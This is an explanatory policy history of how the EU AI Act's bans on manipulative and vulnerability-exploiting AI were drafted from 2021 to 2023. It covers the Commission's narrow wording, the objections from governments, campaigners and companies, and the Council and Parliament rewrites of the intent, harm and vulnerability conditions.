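# How the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI was drafted and contested

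## The Commission's first version of the ban, up to April 2021

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits a short list of AI uses, two of which involve manipulation. Article 5(1)(a), the manipulation clause, bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b), the vulnerability clause, bans systems that do the same by exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. The version that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in April 2021 was narrower on most points. It covered only "subliminal techniques" and vulnerabilities due to age or disability, and the harm had to be physical or psychological. It also required an intention to distort behaviour, whereas under the final Act a distorting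 effect is enough.

The bans sit at the top of a scheme that grades AI by risk. Margrethe Vestager compared the scheme to a pyramid when she presented the proposal on 21 April 2021 (*Speech by Executive Vice-President Vestager at the press conference*). The great majority of applications, such as spam filters, are at the bottom and would face no new rules. Systems like booking chatbots come next and must make clear that people are dealing with a machine. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses mortgage applicants, may go on the market if they meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The prohibited uses are at the top, with fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's yearly global turnover. A manipulative system that falls just outside the ban is high-risk only if it is covered by that tier's own list of products and fields, so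 it may face no duties under the Act.

The binding rules of an EU law are in its articles. The numbered recitals in the preamble explain the articles' purpose and help courts interpret them, but create no duties. This distinction matters for the 2021 ban because some of its tightest limits appeared most plainly in a recital.

Only the Commission can propose a law of this kind. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then amend and adopt it, partly in formal stages and partly in closed-door negotiations known as trilogues (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). The two have equal power in this process (European Parliament briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*), so neither can pass the law without the other. Once adopted, a regulation applies directly in every member state.

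### From "red lines" to a leaked draft

The dispute over whether the EU should prohibit any use of AI began well before there was a bill. In June 2018 the Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI to advise it. Early in its work the group talked of "red lines", meaning uses that nobody should be free to pursue, and of principles that were "non-negotiable". Both expressions had been dropped from the ethics guidelines by the time the group published them in April 2019. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the group, had already listed red lines among the things the guidelines ought to contain, and reported that no non-negotiable ones were left, in slides for a European Parliament event that March (Metzinger 2019). In an op-ed the following month, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the result a compromise of which he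 was "not proud", though still the best in the world on its subject.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that members of the group blamed industry pressure. The group's make-up is consistent with that account. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* counted four experts in ethics among the 52 members and 23 employees of companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM, or 26 industry representatives including those from lobbying associations. But the headcount doesn't show who asked for which deletion, and the fullest complaints come from a member who lost the argument. The dispute was more about whether anything should be banned than about manipulation in particular.

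The White Paper of February 2020, in which the Commission set out its options for regulating AI, also lost a proposed ban before publication. An early draft had floated a ban of three to five years on facial recognition in public places, according to Science|Business' *EU considers sweeping new AI rules, with fines if companies don’t comply* (2021).

The third time, the ban stayed in. On 14 April 2021, a week before the proposal's official launch, *EU eyes strict rules for artificial intelligence* (Heikkilä, 2021) reported in Politico that the Commission meant to ban certain uses of AI. Politico had obtained a draft of the regulation, which according to Tech Monitor dated from January. A Commission spokesperson declined to discuss it, saying "we do not comment on leaks" (Verdict, 2021).

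Causse (2021) posted the earlier draft online as *Proposition de Reglement UE du 21 avril 2021*, a title that makes it look like the official proposal. Article 4 of the draft would have banned AI systems that manipulate "human behaviour, opinions or decisions" through "choice architectures or other elements of user interfaces". A choice architecture is the way a set of options is laid out, such as which box is already ticked or how many clicks it takes to refuse. A second clause would have banned systems that use "information or prediction" about a person or group to target their "vulnerabilities or special circumstances". Both clauses required that the system cause someone "to behave, form an opinion or take a decision to their detriment". The wording looks reliable because EPIC's *Draft EU AI Regulation Would Ban Social Scoring, Limit 'High-Risk' Uses* (2021), a notice from an American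 privacy organisation, quotes phrases from both clauses, and the law firm summary in Hogan Lovells' *The EU releases its new regulation on artificial intelligence* matches the draft on choice architectures and detriment.

These bans were very broad. Tech Monitor reported that some readers thought the second clause sounded a lot like Facebook's ranking of posts or Amazon's product recommendations. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now asked how anyone would determine what is to somebody's detriment, and who would make the assessment. A recital narrowed the bans slightly by confining them to behaviour, opinions and decisions that the person would not have arrived at otherwise. A large exception also allowed public authorities, and those acting for them, to manipulate people where the law authorised it to protect public security, subject to safeguards for others' rights. Sarah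 Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, said these "are not really bans" with such an exception.

The Commission had probably dropped the reference to choice architectures before the public read about it, so this reception probably did not cause the change. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021), dated 16 April, already describes a ban on "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", the wording that the Commission published five days later. Unless the blog revised its post afterwards, a newer draft was circulating within two days of the Politico story.

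### The two clauses of 21 April 2021

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* moved the prohibitions to Article 5 and rewrote both clauses. Each clause sets out five conditions in a single long sentence, and a system had to meet all five to be banned.

The first condition concerns the act. Each clause covers "the placing on the market, putting into service or use" of an AI system, which takes in the company that first sells the system in the EU as well as whoever operates it. (The proposal calls the operator the "user". The person on the receiving end has no special name.)

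The two clauses differ in the means they require. The manipulation clause requires "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness". The proposal does not define "subliminal", but recital 16 refers to "subliminal components individuals cannot perceive", which suggests the narrow sense of a stimulus that the person does not consciously register. A ticked box or a confusing button is visible even to someone who misses its influence, so on this reading the clause excluded most of what the January draft meant by choice architectures. The vulnerability clause covers open as well as hidden techniques, but the system must exploit the vulnerabilities of "a specific group of persons", and only those due to "age, physical or mental disability". The proposal dropped the January draft's "special circumstances", which could plausibly have included debt or bereavement.

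The system must also deploy its technique, or exploit the vulnerability, "in order to" distort behaviour. The January draft had covered systems "designed or used in a manner that" manipulates, which describes what a system does, regardless of anyone's intention. Recital 16 of the published text stresses intention, and adds that it may not be presumed where the distortion results from factors external to the system and outside the control of its provider or user.

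The provider or user must intend to "materially distort" a person's behaviour. The phrase comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's general law against unfair treatment of consumers by businesses. Under its basic test, a commercial practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer. Distortion there means appreciably impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, leading to a transaction that would not otherwise have happened. If a practice foreseeably affects a group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, the test uses the average member of that group instead. The Commission adopted the phrase without the definition and dropped the word "economic", so that the AI ban could cover behaviour that involves no purchase. The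 directive, however, covers practices that lead to a bad purchase even if nobody is hurt.

The last condition in the AI proposal was that the distortion must cause, or be likely to cause, "physical or psychological harm" to that person or someone else. Financial loss alone would not meet this condition, nor would a distorted opinion, which the January draft had expressly mentioned. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this condition "heavily limits" the ban, and many others later raised the same objection.

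*A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Sioli, 2021), a Commission slide presentation of 23 April 2021, illustrated the manipulation clause with an inaudible sound played in truck drivers' cabs to push them to drive for longer than is healthy and safe, with AI used to find the most effective frequency. This example meets every condition of the ban, because the driver cannot hear the sound, the operator plays it to change how long he drives, he does drive longer, and a tired truck driver may well injure himself or somebody else. The ban would not apply if the sound were audible, since the technique would no longer be subliminal, or if the sound induced drivers to spend more at service stations, since the harm would be only financial. It would also not apply if a system for adjusting cabin noise hit on the frequency by accident while its makers wanted only comfort. The driver would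 be just as tired, but nobody would have acted "in order to" keep him driving.

Vestager had used a different example two days earlier, a toy whose voice assistant coaxes a child into danger. She presented it as a case of subliminal techniques, and the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable ‘subliminal’ AI systems* (2021) reported it that way. The example fits badly because a child can hear a talking toy. Sioli placed a nearly identical doll, one that draws a minor into increasingly dangerous challenges "in the guise of a fun or cool game", under the vulnerability clause. That is the right clause, because the doll exploits the child's age. The example still leaves the question of purpose open. A manufacturer is unlikely to set out to endanger children. A more likely case is a doll that was designed to hold a child's attention and drifts into dares, and it is far from clear that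 the 2021 wording covered it.

The published text was broader in some ways, though narrower in others. The Commission removed the public security exception from both clauses, so the ban would have bound police forces and ministries like anyone else. The ban now covered systems likely to cause harm, whereas the January draft referred only to systems "causing" a detrimental act or opinion. It also covered harm to third parties.

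### Why the Commission stopped there

The Commission based its case for a ban on values. Recital 15 of the European Commission proposal describes AI as a source of "novel and powerful tools for manipulative, exploitative and social control practices", which contradict respect for human dignity, freedom, equality and democracy. The Commission told journalists that the ban targeted systems that "manipulate human behaviour to circumvent users’ free will", as quoted in Research Professional News' *Ethical studies of artificial intelligence systems that “distort” human behaviour*. Read literally, that description would cover much online advertising.

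The Commission explained why it kept the ban so much narrower than the slogan in the explanatory memorandum at the front of the bill. The proposal was meant to impose only the minimum necessary requirements and to avoid unduly hindering technological development. Recital 16 accordingly exempts legitimate research into manipulative systems, provided that it follows recognised ethical standards and does not expose people to harm. For milder risks of manipulation, the Commission preferred disclosure, and it cited those risks to justify the transparency duties for chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes. It wrote that other manipulative or exploitative practices affecting adults "could be covered by" data protection, consumer protection and digital services legislation, which guarantees that people are properly informed and can choose not to be subject to profiling.

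Existing law covered only some of the manipulation that the ban left out. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers manipulation that costs consumers money, so excluding financial harm from the AI ban left a smaller gap than it appears. But the directive applies only to businesses' dealings with consumers, so it does not protect voters from manipulation by campaigns or workers from manipulation by employers. Data protection law helps only where the system processes personal data. The Digital Services Act, which was to set new duties for online platforms, was itself still a Commission proposal in April 2021.

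## What critics, companies and governments objected to, 2021-2022

Nearly everyone who commented on the two clauses in 2021 and 2022 criticized the drafting, but they disagreed about whether to widen or narrow the ban. Consumer and digital rights groups asked the EU to remove conditions so that the ban would cover more, and several governments agreed with them about the conditions on harm or vulnerability. Other governments worried that the ban would cover ordinary advertising or social media. One think tank opposed any ban on subliminal techniques.

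Campaigners and companies mostly made their case in the Commission's public consultation of summer 2021. Governments had until 26 October to send written comments to the Council. That November, the Council's secretariat gathered comments from 17 countries in one table. A second table, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), added Hungary and Ireland. These were early positions. Denmark called its comments preliminary, and the Netherlands said only that it was "carefully considering" the harms in Article 5. The Council removed some entries before releasing the main table. France commented on other parts of the bill, but the released tables contain no French comment on either clause. Germany is not among the 19 countries.

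### What counts as "subliminal"

Belgium and Denmark asked for a definition of "subliminal techniques", Sweden suggested putting one in the recitals, and Italy asked for more clarity. Poland noted that the threshold of perception may differ from person to person. A sound that one driver cannot hear may be audible to another, so whether a system is legal could depend on who is driving. Poland wanted the law to set parameters for the forbidden techniques, and predicted "far-reaching regulatory uncertainty" without them.

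Google and Facebook also complained that the term "subliminal techniques" was unclear, according to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022), a briefing from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. The institute proposed deleting the term so that the clause would apply to any manipulative technique. EPIC, the American privacy organisation, had asked for the same in August 2021. The institute reasoned that a stimulus normally counts as subliminal only if it lasts less than 50 milliseconds, whereas people consciously perceive most of what AI systems show them. An advert timed to appear when someone is thirsty would escape the ban because the person sees it.

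Deleting the word would have moved the difficulty to "manipulative", which the Future of Life Institute admits is hard to define. It lists typical features instead, such as trickery, pressure and indifference to the target's own goals. Companies would have had reason to worry, because some of the institute's examples are everyday features of the web, including a platform that starts the next video automatically and a site that tells users how many of their friends like something.

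The German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) wanted to go further. Its *Artificial Intelligence Needs* (2021) proposed a general ban on AI systems that exploit "dark patterns", interface designs that unfairly undermine people's choices. Its examples were services that make it hard to unsubscribe and video games that push players into purchases. Gamers in Germany spent almost €1.8 billion on in-game purchases in 2018, though vzbv does not estimate how much of that came from manipulation. The proposal would have brought back most of what the Commission's leaked draft had called choice architectures. It would also have banned systems that present choices "in a non-neutral manner", which is very broad if taken literally, because any menu has to list one option first.

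Ireland was worried about this kind of breadth. It asked the drafters to distinguish "distorting" someone's behaviour from the persuasive suggestions and advertising already common on the web, which influence consumers in the advertiser's favour. Estonia asked whether "distort" meant a change for the worse. If it didn't, Estonia preferred a more neutral word such as "affect".

*EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, written by Grady for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argued in October 2022 that the ban rested on a myth. The popular belief in subliminal advertising dates from 1957, when James Vicary claimed to have raised popcorn sales by 57 per cent with a message hidden in a film. The experiment was a hoax. Grady cites a 2004 meta-analysis that found no statistically significant effect of subliminal techniques, and later work suggesting that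 they can at best prompt actions a person already intends.

He also warned that the ban would keep useful products out of Europe, such as a dieting device that reduces hunger through imperceptible vibrations, or a spa treatment with calming AI-generated scents. This warning is hard to reconcile with his argument that subliminal stimuli barely work. If he was right about that, the dieting device would barely work either, and Europeans would lose little by going without it. The clause also applied only where harm was at least likely, and calming scents rarely cause harm.

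Another option was to keep the word "subliminal" and read it broadly. Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) argued for this in detail in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, with funding from Huawei. They begin with the narrow definition, under which a technique is subliminal if it aims to influence behaviour through a stimulus that the person does not notice. Psychologists define such a stimulus as strong enough to change behaviour measurably but too weak for the person to report perceiving it. In one experiment, researchers used vibrations in the seat and seatbelt to tell drivers about their energy consumption. Driving economy improved, even among drivers who said they had not felt the vibrations.

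Under the broad definition, a technique is subliminal if the person is likely to remain unaware of any one of the following:

- the attempt to influence them
- how the influence works
- its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs

The definition can cover a stimulus that people plainly see. Bermúdez and colleagues apply it to adverts matched to a Facebook user's predicted personality, which led to 50 per cent more purchases in one disputed study. They also apply it to Uber's messages telling drivers who might log off that they were a few dollars short of an arbitrary earnings target. They include search rankings because a 2014 study found that reordering the same 30 results could shift voting preferences by more than 20 per cent, while many participants noticed nothing.

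They give legal, scientific and ethical reasons for the broad reading. By the time they wrote, the Council had reworded recital 16 to mention techniques that people notice but cannot resist. Imperceptible stimuli have weak and short-lived effects, and what counts as imperceptible varies from person to person and with tiredness. Most of the AI-driven influence that troubles ethicists involves stimuli people can see.

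One objection to the broad definition is that it covers almost everything. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that many AI systems do not influence decisions at all, that a "technique" must produce the unawareness predictably, and that the clause still required material distortion and harm. The last reply matters most because few people know how any targeted advert works. Most such adverts would therefore meet the unawareness condition, and the clause's scope would depend almost entirely on the other conditions. Bermúdez and colleagues meant the definition as an ethical guide for designers and did not claim that following it would be enough to comply with the law.

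### Whether anyone has to intend it

According to the Future of Life Institute, BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, wanted to delete "in order to", the words that required intent, because AI can do manipulative harm without anyone intending it. BEUC added in *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021) that even where intent exists, it may be hidden or impossible to prove. For example, sellers of stalking software market it as a way for parents to track their children.

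Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius described how a vendor could get around the ban by selling a general-purpose system and leaving the customer to configure it for manipulation. The vendor would be unlikely to admit that it had intended that use. The ban improved on consumer law by covering the sale of manipulative systems as well as their use, but this loophole weakened that improvement.

The clauses also did not make clear whether a company had to intend the harm itself or only the distortion of behaviour that led to it. vzbv thought they required intent to harm and concluded that the manipulation clause would probably be unenforceable, because no provider would admit to that. Estonia suggested that a company should still have to intend the distortion, but that the ban should apply whether it caused the harm "intentionally or unintentionally". Under that wording, the maker of a talking doll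 that deliberately steers children's behaviour could not escape the ban by saying that it never meant to hurt them.

Sweden, by contrast, wanted to add "intentionally" to the vulnerability clause to confine it to systems meant to do physical or psychological harm and so reduce the risk of including social media. Its proposed wording did not achieve this, because it put "intentionally" next to "distort" instead of "harm", and there the word added little to "in order to". But the comment shows that at least one government saw the intent requirement as a way to protect the big platforms, the same companies that many campaigners had in mind.

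Requiring intent can be defended on principle. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius use a definition of manipulation with four conditions: the manipulator intentionally and covertly makes use of someone else's decision-making, to further the manipulator's own ends, by exploiting some vulnerability. On this view, influence must be intentional to count as manipulation, and a law without an intent test would cover harmful influence in general. The Commission's text echoed most of these conditions but replaced the manipulator's own ends with harm to the victim. The ban would therefore not have covered a company that covertly exploited people's weaknesses for profit unless someone suffered physical or psychological harm.

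Deleting "in order to" may still have been the better choice for enforcement, since a system can develop manipulative methods that no one at the company chose. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius read recital 16, which limited when intent could be presumed, as excluding harm that arises from the interaction between a system and its users, such as discriminatory ratings on dating apps. BEUC doubted whether harm caused by social networks could fall under the ban.

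### Which harms, and harm to whom

Financial loss was the most widely noticed gap in the draft ban. BEUC and vzbv wanted the law to recognise economic harm, and at least four governments made similar requests. Sweden proposed adding "material" harm, which it said included financial harm. Poland wanted the article to take account of economic interests. Italy suggested "physical or psychological and economic harm". Read literally, this would have required financial loss in addition to physical or psychological harm, but Italy clearly meant to widen the clause. Austria suggested replacing "physical or psychological" with "material and unjustified", to cover economic harm without making the ban too broad.

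Others wanted no harm condition at all. Slovakia called it unnecessary and hard to prove. In its *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), the European Digital Rights network (EDRi) objected that individuals would have to show actual or future harm from opaque systems, under a law that gave them no way to lodge a complaint.

Access Now's *submission to the European Commission’s adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) argued that materially distorting a person's behaviour always violates freedom of thought and human dignity, even if the person benefits. It also argued that victims should not bear the burden of proof, since someone who has been manipulated successfully may never find out. The experiment with vibrating car seats tests the argument about dignity, because the drivers saved fuel and some never knew why. Many people would find that harmless, or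 would say that a useful signal about fuel consumption doesn't distort anything. If so, only the undefined phrase "materially distort" separates acceptable influence from the forbidden kind.

Estonia thought the ban should still require harm or a likelihood of harm. This seems right if the list of banned techniques is long, because banning every manipulative technique without a harm test would cover a great deal of ordinary marketing. A ban on imperceptible stimuli alone doesn't need the test, since honest businesses rarely need such stimuli. Each of the critics' demands was reasonable, but meeting all of them would have produced an enormously broad law.

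Keeping the harm condition left the problem of how to measure harm. Czechia pointed out that people differ in what harms them psychologically, and expected "huge problems" in practice. Belgium asked for definitions of physical and psychological harm and of the causal link between the technique and the harm. Spain thought "likely" was too open and proposed "reasonably likely", which is slightly narrower and appears in the final Act.

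Harm can also build up without any single serious event. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius mentioned services that personalise content to keep people, including children, engaged for longer. They compared the clauses unfavourably with domestic abuse law, which increasingly considers patterns of control as well as separate assaults. Responsibility can also be divided, for instance when one company's system classifies people by their emotions and another company uses the classification to hurt them. BEUC asked for recitals making clear that harm can result from exposure over time and from several actors together. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested looking beyond harm tests to rules like the one in Canadian privacy law that permits only what a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

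The 2021 text also covered only harm to individuals. EDRi objected that many systems target whole groups, and asked for the manipulation clause to cover harm to groups too. The Future of Life Institute wanted to add harm to society, because political manipulation may do each voter very little harm and still damage an election. It recognised that "societal harm" was vague and suggested two ways to limit it. The law could refer to EU founding values such as democracy, equality and the rule of law, or it could borrow the concept of systemic risk from the Digital Services Act and apply it only to very large platforms. With either limit, a court would still have to decide how much one system had affected an election result, which is harder than tracing an injury to a product such as a doll.

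### Whose vulnerabilities

The vulnerability clause protected only people who were vulnerable because of age or disability. EDRi and Amnesty International thought this list was far too short because EU law protects many other characteristics elsewhere. Access Now proposed adding every ground on which the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination, including sex, race, religion, political opinion and property. It also wanted to add mental health status, migration status and gender identity. Under its proposal, the ban would apply to systems that exploit these vulnerabilities "intentionally or not", without requiring proof of harm.

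Austria wanted the ban to cover people's "social or economic situation", and to protect individuals as well as groups where a system exploits their "known or predicted personality". It argued that data analysis can discover very individual traits and that anyone can become vulnerable in certain situations. This approach is closer to how targeting works than a list from discrimination law is. A gambling app, for example, would profit more from knowing that a customer is in debt and tends to chase his losses than from knowing his religion.

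Poland also wanted the article to cover more kinds of vulnerability, but saw a risk in protecting people too much. A recommendation system might stop offering certain products to older people to avoid exploiting them, and so exclude them because of their age. Poland also asked whether a system would need information about a user's disability to protect that user. Access Now had seen the need to identify disabled people as a further reason for the ban, since a system would have to do so before it could target them, which is itself highly intrusive.

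### Whether existing law was enough

Denmark accepted banning uses of AI only in exceptional cases of serious and irreparable harm that nothing else could prevent. It found the categories in Article 5 "very broad" and wanted to limit them to practices that other laws did not address. Czechia asked the Commission to prove that existing law fell short, and warned of barriers to market entry and high administrative costs.

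Czechia pointed in particular to the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, the EU's law on television and video services, which says that commercial communications "shall not use subliminal techniques". It wondered whether similar wording would suit the AI Act better. This would have made the ban stricter in one respect, because the directive's rule requires neither intent nor harm. Access Now cited an earlier version of the same rule as a precedent for dropping the harm condition.

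Grady listed the directive too, along with the Digital Services Act's rule against dark patterns, and concluded that the AI ban was redundant. He proposed that companies tell customers when they use subliminal techniques. Systems that distort behaviour without this disclosure would count as high-risk, so companies could still sell them once the systems passed the required checks. But the directive covers only audiovisual advertising, and the rule on dark patterns covers only online platforms, so neither would apply to a sound played in a truck driver's cab.

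Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius agreed that the clauses added little to existing law, but they blamed the narrow drafting. The ban covered more than purchases, but they thought the harm condition cancelled most of that gain. They suspected a cynic would think the Commission cared more about the prohibitions' "rhetorical value than practical effect".

The ban's narrow drafting mattered more because the proposal might have stopped member states from adding their own bans. BEUC warned that the proposal would prevent member states from restricting AI systems the EU had left unregulated, and wanted a recital allowing national limits in the public interest. Slovakia feared that any use of AI the regulation did not forbid or restrict would automatically count as lawful. Poland asked whether member states could introduce further prohibitions or would have to wait for the EU to amend the regulation.

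## How Council and Parliament rewrote the ban, 2022-2024

The Council and Parliament each rewrote both clauses before negotiating with each other. In the final law, the manipulation clause follows Parliament's version almost word for word, while the vulnerability clause combines both versions. The Council dropped the requirement of intent first, although some later commentary credits Parliament.

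### The Council's first draft

Slovenia, which held the Council's presidency in the second half of 2021, circulated a compromise text on 29 November, about a month after the deadline for governments' comments. This was the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a title the Council's later drafts share. In both clauses, Slovenia replaced "in order to" with "with the objective to or the effect of". It also changed "likely" harm to "reasonably likely", as Spain had proposed, and added "social or economic situation" to the grounds of vulnerability, as Austria had proposed.

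Under the new wording, the ban could apply if someone intended a system to distort behaviour or if the system did so in practice. It would now cover the noise system in a truck cab that finds a harmful frequency by accident, and the doll that gradually starts suggesting dares because they hold a child's attention. The redrafted recital 16 added that the ban did not require anyone to have intended the harm.

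The presidency's cover note includes the longer list of vulnerabilities among the main changes to the prohibitions but does not mention the new test. The summary at the front of the Council's final position also omits the test. This may be why some commentators date it to Parliament's vote of June 2023, 18 months after it first appeared. Bermúdez and colleagues quoted it from the Council's text before that vote.

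Slovenia kept the Commission's sentence on external factors, which limits when intention may be presumed, but narrowed it to factors that the company could not reasonably foresee and mitigate. A dating app, for instance, can foresee that some users will rate others unfairly. But the sentence still concerned only intention, which the ban no longer required, so on a strict reading it would not protect a company whose system distorted behaviour in a way that nobody could have foreseen.

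The recital now also covered harm to groups and harm that accumulates over time, which BEUC had requested. Slovenia replaced the recital's exemption for research into manipulative systems with an exemption from the whole regulation for all AI systems built solely for scientific research.

The harm still had to be physical or psychological, even though at least four governments had wanted the ban to cover economic harm. The justification in the recital was that consumer law already prohibits unfair commercial practices that cost consumers money. However, that law does not protect workers from their employers.

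### The general approach of December 2022

France and then Czechia took over the drafting in 2022. Recital 16 already had roughly its final form in the Council of the European Union's third compromise text, dated 23 September 2022. It described imperceptible sounds and images, and "other subliminal techniques" that people do not consciously notice or cannot resist even if they do, for example in virtual reality. It also added assurances for medical treatment and ordinary commerce.

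The recital had meanwhile narrowed the new ground of vulnerability to "a specific social or economic situation" that makes people easier to exploit. Its examples are people living in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. The reference to minorities brings in some of the characteristics from discrimination law that Access Now had wanted to add. Extreme poverty is a strict standard, and a customer with a salary and large gambling debts might not meet it.

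The Council of the European Union's fourth compromise text (October 2022) lists only changes on biometric identification for Article 5, so governments had probably settled the two manipulation clauses by then. Their ambassadors approved the whole text unanimously on 18 November, and ministers adopted it on 6 December as the Council's negotiating position, or general approach.

Several changes elsewhere in the Council of the European Union's general approach, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), also affected the ban:

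- **National security.** The regulation would not apply to AI systems used for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by public or private bodies. An intelligence service could therefore use a manipulative system that the ban denied to everyone else. This was narrower than the exception in the Commission's leaked draft, because policing and public security stayed within the regulation.
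- **General-purpose systems.** The Slovenian text had provided that these systems would trigger none of the regulation's requirements, which left it unclear whether the ban applied to them. The general approach made clear that it did. Together with the effect test, this made it harder for a vendor to sell a general-purpose system for manipulation and then deny having intended that use.
- **Private use.** People using AI for purely personal purposes would have almost no obligations as users. This probably left out someone who uses an AI system to manipulate a partner, though the ban could still apply to the company that sold it.
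- **Complaints.** Anyone with reason to think that a company had broken the rules could complain to the national authority. EDRi had criticized the Commission's proposal for lacking such a right.

### What Parliament added

The Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache led Parliament's work. In their draft report of April 2022, they added a ban on predictive policing to Article 5. Other members then tabled thousands of amendments to the bill, and the political groups spent months merging them into compromises. The groups reached a deal in late April 2023, the lead committees approved it in May, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

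Parliament's manipulation clause kept "subliminal techniques" and added "or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The added phrase is not in the Council's general approach, but it was circulating in Parliament by the April deal. The adopted amendments do not show which member or group first suggested it. It looks like a compromise between those who wanted to ban all harmful manipulation and those who feared the ban would affect ordinary advertising. It would extend the ban to techniques people can see, such as a chatbot's lies, but "purposefully" seems meant to exclude accidental influence. Those who later had to apply the clause had trouble reconciling that word with a test based on effects.

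Parliament also added a definition of material distortion to the manipulation clause, based on the one in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law. The Commission had left this definition out. Under Parliament's text, a system had to distort behaviour "by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision", and so cause a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. The directive refers to a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy something. Parliament left out "transactional", so the clause could also apply to decisions about how to vote or whether to see a doctor.

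This definition made the clause clearer but harder to enforce. In the truck example, an authority would have to show that the sound impaired the driver's judgement and that he would have stopped without it. That is difficult to prove for one driver on one night, because he might have kept driving anyway. Companies that test different versions of a system on thousands of people may have better evidence, since the results can show how many people changed their behaviour, though not which ones. Such evidence could be used under Parliament's clause because it also covers distorting the behaviour of "a group of persons". It is less clear how the definition applies to someone who scrolls through videos for three hours without ever deciding to.

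Parliament did not add this test to the vulnerability clause. Under that clause, an authority would still have to show material distortion, but it would not have to establish whether a small child could make an informed decision.

In both clauses, "significant harm" replaced "physical or psychological harm", which allowed financial loss to count but excluded minor harm of any kind. If a video game manipulates a million players into spending €5 each, the harm to each player is hardly significant, but together they lose €5 million. The manipulation clause could arguably cover this, because it refers to significant harm to a "group of persons" as well as to individuals. The argument is weaker under the vulnerability clause, which refers only to harm to a person. Neither clause mentions harm to society or democracy, which the Future of Life Institute had wanted to include.

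Parliament's vulnerability clause was much broader than the Council's. It protected individuals as well as members of groups, and it covered "known or predicted personality traits", an idea Austria had put to the Council in 2021. It also used the word "including" to present its listed vulnerabilities as examples, so the ban could have covered a system that exploited loneliness or a recent bereavement. The Council's text required the vulnerability to be due to one of the grounds it listed.

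Finally, Parliament added an exception to the manipulation clause for systems used for "approved therapeutical purposes" with the specific informed consent of the patient or a legal guardian. The exception applied only to subliminal techniques, so a therapist who used a harmless deception, such as a placebo, would have had to rely on the absence of significant harm to avoid the ban.

### Calls for definitions

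Parliament left most of its new terms undefined. In August 2023, Matija Franklin, Philip Moreira Tomei and Rebecca Gorman proposed definitions in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. They argued that "personality traits" was too narrow and that the law should protect a person's whole psychometric profile, or everything that psychological measurement can reveal about them. They also wanted the ban to cover distorted preferences as well as distorted behaviour, since each influences the other. A recommendation system may gradually change what someone wants without pushing them into any particular act.

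Their definition of an informed decision has four parts. The person must understand the relevant information, the information must be accurate, the person must not have been manipulated, and the person must understand how AI has influenced the decision. The third part is circular here, because Parliament's clause uses the loss of an informed decision to identify harmful manipulation. The fourth is very demanding, because few people understand how a recommendation system chose what they see, so most decisions made with the help of one would count as uninformed. As with the broad definition of "subliminal", the harm threshold would then be almost the only limit on the ban.

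Franklin, Tomei and Gorman were also wary of the exception for therapy, because the European Medicines Agency does not regulate digital therapeutics. This was a good objection, since Parliament required the purpose to be "approved" but did not specify who would approve it.

The negotiators adopted none of the proposed definitions. The final Act does not define "subliminal", "manipulative" or "deceptive", and both clauses still refer only to behaviour.

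### The trilogues

The first trilogue took place on 14 June 2023, immediately after Parliament's vote. More followed in July and October, and the negotiators reached a political agreement in December. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets out the three institutions' starting texts side by side.

The best evidence of what they argued about is a note that the presidency sent to national ambassadors on 17 October, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Its section on prohibitions covers six topics:

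- live biometric identification in public places
- biometric identification from recordings
- emotion recognition
- sorting people by sensitive characteristics using biometric data
- collecting facial images from the internet to build databases
- predictive policing

The presidency suggested a package deal in which Parliament would give up some of its new bans and the Council would agree to classify those uses as high-risk, possibly with extra safeguards. Live biometric identification would stay banned, with narrower exceptions for the police than the Council had wanted.

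The note does not mention the manipulation or vulnerability clauses, so it gives no evidence that they were part of the bargain over policing. The two sides still had to settle differences over harm, personality traits and therapy. Officials most likely resolved these in technical meetings while the politicians concentrated on biometrics, but one note is not enough to rule out a dispute at another stage.

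The note records a disagreement about remedies that affects both clauses. The two sides had agreed that people could complain to national authorities. Parliament also wanted an explicit right to go to court, which the member states considered unnecessary because national law already provided one.

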